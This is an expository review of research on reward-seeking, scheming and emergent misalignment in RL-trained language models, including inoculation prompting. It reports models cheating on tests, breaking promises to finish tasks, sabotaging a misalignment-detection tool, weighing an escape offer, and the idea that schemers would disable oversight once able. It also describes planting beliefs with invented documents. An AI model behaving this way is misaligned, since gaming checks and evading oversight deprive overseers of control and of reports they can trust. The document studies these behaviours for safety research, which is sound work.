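A second, stricter prediction is that the behaviour will appear even when the model can't be imitating what it has read about AI, for example because its pretraining text didn't mention AI. Both predictions are useful because they can be proved wrong. But they are demanding enough that a model could do a lot of harm in pursuit of good scores without fulfilling either.

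### Several motives that fit the same training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris address this question with what they call the behavioural selection model. They ask which patterns of thought, by controlling a model's actions in training, cause training to keep those patterns. The patterns that do this best are the most likely to control the finished model.

Three families of motive do about equally well in training. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself, or something close to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. A schemer wants influence because it would help with some unrelated long-term goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour, such as wanting tests to pass and users to feel flattered. All three kinds of model would do the task in training, and would cheat when cheating would earn more reward.

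A schemer and a kludge could act very differently after training. The schemer might disable oversight once it could, while the kludge would be less likely to do something so different from what had worked in training.

Reward alone doesn't determine whether training produces a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a kludge, so other influences must. Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* calls these "implicit priors". One of them is simplicity. A fitness-seeker and a schemer each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so a wide range of tasks can strengthen it, whereas each part of a kludge applies only to some tasks. But a schemer also has to work out repeatedly that scoring well serves its real goal. If training never requires that reasoning, it may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

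A general motive such as reward-seeking could prevail over a kludge of narrower motives even if the kludge is more likely to form at first. Suppose the kludge is 100 times as likely to form at the start, but has a 1% chance of failing on each new kind of task. Its chance of handling 500 kinds without a failure is about 0.7%, which is low enough to cancel its head start. This assumes that training discards the kludge when it fails, but gradient updates could just as well repair it by adding another motive.

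It is also unclear how much simpler a general motive makes a model. A commenter on Mallen's essay pointed out that the motive to do well on tests is a very small part of what a model needs to learn. A model that writes programs has to learn how to write them whether its motive is a high score or something else.

The details of the update rule can matter more than the word "reward" suggests. In basic policy-gradient RL, the update for an action at step *t* is proportional to the return, which counts only the rewards from that step onwards and discounts later ones:

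$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step, waiting gives the higher total reward. But with a discount factor γ of 0.5, the return is 1 for taking the reward now and 0.75 for waiting, so the update favours taking it now. Redwood Research concludes that training might produce a model that seeks the highest return for each action rather than the highest reward for the whole task. Language models are usually trained with a single reward at the end and no discounting, in which case every action has the same return and the two motives lead to the same behaviour.

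The priors are hard to estimate, and people who accept the model disagree about them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Anders and Alex compare models that pursue reward on the current task with models that also have goals for what happens afterwards. They think RL favours the first kind, particularly when training continues after deployment, but that the tendencies a model had before RL might favour the second. They consider the first kind most likely but call the outcome "not obvious".

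A later clarification of the behavioural selection model lists further gaps. The model leaves out reflection, although an AI system that thinks about its own aims might change them, and this could be the dominant influence. It also leaves out anything like culture. Much of what people want comes from other people and not from natural selection, and AI systems that keep memories and communicate with one another might similarly develop new motives after training. So the model is better for listing possibilities than for making predictions. It shows why good behaviour in training is compatible with several motives, but it doesn't supply the priors needed to judge how likely each one is.

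### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test which motive a model has by changing what it believes about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused RL run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed.

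The experiments used invented documents because models often recognise a test. When a prompt directly stated what the grader wanted, some models treated this as a trap and chose the other side.

The documents had to describe both parties. In preliminary experiments with only one, models drew conclusions about the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law. With two opposing preferences, the researchers could measure which side a model took:

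$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

*R* is how often the model uses the style, and logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps differences visible near 0% and 100%. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

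Across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, leadership or EU law against one another, so the trend is unlikely to be just a result of later versions learning the documents better.

The most striking result concerned honesty. The model had promised its supervisor something and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise:

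| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. Telling the late version that the grader rewards finishing the task changed its behaviour little, which suggests that it already assumed this.

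These results fit better with a general tendency in o3 to do whatever the grader rewards than with a set of fixed habits. They are hard to explain if RL left o3 with only fixed habits, since a fixed habit of using single quotation marks wouldn't change because of a document about the grader. A general tendency would be expected if RL had strengthened thoughts about reward that the model already had from pretraining. Related work by OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task would be graded or overseen as capabilities training went on.

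The evidence is limited because it comes mainly from coding tasks and from one RL run, which the researchers didn't compare with a run that used a different reward. The released o3 also had safety training. In a separate experiment with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. This experiment is closer to a controlled comparison. Other researchers have linked such training to misbehaviour well beyond cheating.

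The results of this test are also consistent with Turner's predictions. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task still finishes the task, and none of the models in these comparisons had to tamper with its reward to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as letting beliefs about the grader guide behaviour, which is much broader than valuing reward above everything else.

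The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it for some other purpose. The researchers who studied o3's reasoning about grading similarly warned that such reasoning "may be hard to classify definitively as terminal rather than instrumental", a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical response to their work.

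Redwood Research suggests offering a model real control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A model that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, while a schemer would have reason to hold back to keep its developers' trust. This works only if the model believes the offer, and a model that has learned to look for hidden graders might well assume this was another test.

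## The same cheating learned under different instructions

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat made it side with its grader more often, and such training may change a model much more broadly. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (released 21 November 2025), researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model to cheat on programming tasks, and it also began to lie about its goals and sabotage safety research. When they kept the reward and update rule the same but told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved much better.

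### From cheating to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, who ran the study, first had to get the models to try cheating, so that RL would have cheating to reinforce. They told the models about ways to pass a task's tests without solving the task. Some models got hints in the system prompt. Others learned the methods before RL by training on invented documents, and got no hints during RL. The RL used real programming tasks from the development of Claude.

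The researchers then tested for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers and users want. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that misalignment rose sharply on every test exactly when the model learned to cheat.

Most of the tests had little in common with the training tasks. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* describes one in which the model, working as a customer service agent, found a hidden offer from a group of hackers to free it from its restrictions if it gave them access to the system. The model declined, but in its reasoning it weighed a missed chance to remove its safety constraints against the risk of detection. Other tests gave it opportunities to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that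 when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Further RL based on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chat, but it was still misaligned in programming tasks.

### A statement of permission

Adding such permission is called inoculation prompting. One version includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The Decoder reports that prompts encouraging the model to cheat greatly reduced its misalignment, while prompts strictly warning against cheating led to the most misalignment. Anthropic says it already uses the method when training Claude, as a precaution against cheating that its staff fail to notice.

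Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so cheating was the way to pass. They used five runs for each condition and combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. The models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that trained on a repaired version of the problems and never cheated.

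In RL, changing the prompt also changes the training examples, because the model writes its own answers. A model with permission to cheat tends to start sooner. Jose and Stastny point out that this doesn't necessarily mean it trains on cheating for longer, because once a model cheats every time, its answers all earn the same reward and it learns almost nothing more from GRPO.

### Insecure code for a good reason

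An earlier experiment isolates the effect of the prompt better. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment, an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that humans should be enslaved. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

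In another version of the dataset, the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Only the users' messages differed; the assistant's answers, the objective and the update rule were the same. Models trained on this version seemed to stay aligned.

*Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, turned this observation into a general method for supervised fine-tuning. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, which would ordinarily teach it both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, though often still in capitals.

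A second version of the experiment used Spanish for half the training answers and French for the other half. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples carried the prompt about Spanish, it reliably answered in French. A blunter prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code and on two other datasets. The models still learned to write insecure code.

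### Why a bad instruction might help

The proposed explanation is that training strengthens whatever would make the output more likely, given the prompt. If the prompt already makes the output likely, training changes the model less.

A model with two weights can illustrate this. Let *m* represent a generally bad character, which makes lying and sabotage more likely as well as cheating. Let *c* be the effect of a sentence in the prompt, with *x* equal to 1 if the sentence is there and 0 if it isn't. The model cheats with probability

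$$P(\text{cheat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+cx)}}$$

Suppose *m* starts at −3, so the model cheats about 5% of the time without the sentence. Training continues, always with the sentence present, until the model cheats 95% of the time, which requires *m* + *c* to reach 2.94. Both weights have the same gradient, so they rise by equal amounts.

| Sentence in training | *c* at the start | Cheating at the start, with the sentence | Rise in *m* | Cheating afterwards, without the sentence |
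|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 4 | 73% | 0.97 | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 5% | 2.97 | 49% |
| Warning | −2 | 0.7% | 3.97 | 73% |

Permission does the least damage to the model's character and a warning does the most, as in Anthropic's experiments. But the table shows two effects. Permission reduces the total change that training has to make, because cheating is less surprising. Any fixed sentence, even an irrelevant one, also absorbs half of the change. With no sentence, *m* would have to rise by 5.94, and the model would cheat 95% of the time.

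Tan and colleagues emphasise the reduction in surprise, but Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the other effect also contributes. They report that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a newly learned trait to that prompt, so the trait appears less often without it.

Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that an arbitrary prompt isn't enough when the training data is insecure code. A prompt saying that the model's code often had a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a very similar prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not. The effect of a prompt's content and the effect of having any prompt at all probably vary in importance between tasks, so a fair test of inoculation needs an irrelevant prompt as a control.

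A simpler theory is that a model which cheats with permission is being obedient, and therefore doesn't learn to defy its developers. A researcher who worked on another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues, says this was the project's original theory but now doubts it. The researcher now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. In the example, if *c* started at 7, the model would cheat 98% of the time with the sentence present. Supervised training on data with 95% cheating would then lower *m* slightly.

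### A belief in place of a prompt

If permission works because the model believes that cheating is acceptable, teaching it that belief in earlier training should have the same effect. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably and kept doing so when challenged. It also approved more of its own cheating answers.

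After RL, however, these models were more misaligned than those that had never seen the documents. Their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so even the least misaligned was slightly worse than the most misaligned of the other five. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. In the example, the documents may have raised *m* itself, as the model already did worse on one of the misalignment tests before any RL.

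In another experiment, the documents described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents reasoned this way much more often after it learned to cheat, while learning to cheat without the documents had little effect on a model's moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of RL tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

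### Misalignment that depends on the prompt

In the two-weight example, *c* also rises, and that change remains in the model after training. The model trained with permission cheats 12% of the time without the sentence, but 95% of the time if someone puts the sentence back. Prompts that resemble the sentence might have a similar effect.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the models that had learned to write insecure code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were placed in a message about preparing materials for a class. With the same message, the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

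They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model later showed misalignment under innocent prompts, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Training with a system prompt may teach the model to make its good behaviour depend on the system prompt, and a harmless prompt can then be similar enough to the training prompt to trigger the bad behaviour.

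All of this was supervised fine-tuning on text the model hadn't written. To get closer to RL, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by a Qwen model. When given the exact training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own text and 22% after training on Qwen's. Variants of the prompt triggered no misalignment in the model trained on its own text. Training Qwen3-32B on its own text did not substantially help. So inoculation may succeed in RL partly because the model writes its own examples, but tests without the training prompt could still overestimate how well it works.

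### Cheating without the rest

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the original misalignment, let alone the effect of permission. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when the prompt contained hints, but the misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, an Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned responses in at most 5.5% of trials on three other tests.

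Golechha and colleagues then trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt. On the two tests that showed most of the misalignment, the highest rates came from models trained with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But they ran each version only once, and most of the rates were low. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that the wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions.

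They also found a possible effect of the training algorithm. When β, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, was larger, models more often cheated after reasoning as if they were solving the problem honestly, and showed less misalignment. The researchers suspect that these models had memorised the cheating without reasoning about it. Their detailed comparison used only two runs, which is too few to establish the cause.

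Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming tasks. Both models discovered how to cheat without being given hints or documents about it, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

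Warnings didn't change this. Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe. The models' reward fell briefly and then recovered. Their reasoning never mentioned the prompt, and they didn't become misaligned. They weren't immune to misalignment, since both became misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code.

One explanation Yudelson and Ivanov offer is that their tasks required many different ways of cheating, so the models may have learned a collection of tricks instead of a single trait. Another is that hints or documents might matter because they present cheating as one recognisable kind of behaviour, which the model already associates with a bad character. A commenter on their post noted that their tests might have missed misalignment that appears only in contexts resembling training. Another commenter said that several earlier attempts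 to produce emergent misalignment through RL had failed and were never published. If so, the published results make the effect look more common than it is.

Even where RL does produce misalignment, inoculation prompting doesn't always prevent it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned through RL to give risky advice. With inoculation prompting, misalignment still spread to other prompts in at least one run. Training beforehand on a broad set of documents about unsafe behaviour prevented this in every run, whereas documents about subjects such as baking did not. This is more encouraging than Jose and Stastny's result with documents, but nobody has yet tested the two methods on the same model and tasks.

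### What someone would have needed to know

We can predict from the algorithm that a model will cheat if it tries cheating and the tests reward it, but the algorithm gives us no reason to expect the cheating to spread to sabotage and lies. The prompt appears in the policy gradient as the *s* in π(*a* | *s*), so changing it could change what the model learns. But permission to cheat and a warning against it are both strings of tokens in the formula, and we can't tell from the formula which will lead to more misalignment.

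To predict the direction, one would have to know how strongly each prompt makes the pretrained model cheat before training, which is easy to measure, and how the model connects cheating with other bad conduct. That connection is harder to measure because asking the model about it may give the wrong answer, as it did after Jose and Stastny's documents. One would also have to know whether the prompt affects the model at all, since Yudelson and Ivanov's warning seemed to have no effect on their models.

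Earlier experiments provided some of this knowledge. The version of the insecure-code data with legitimate requests came out months before Anthropic's study, and both papers called *Inoculation Prompting* appeared the month before it. Someone could have predicted the result by analogy with these experiments, but we can't tell from the order of publication whether Anthropic's researchers did so before running their own.

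Tan and colleagues also showed directly that the starting model matters. They taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.
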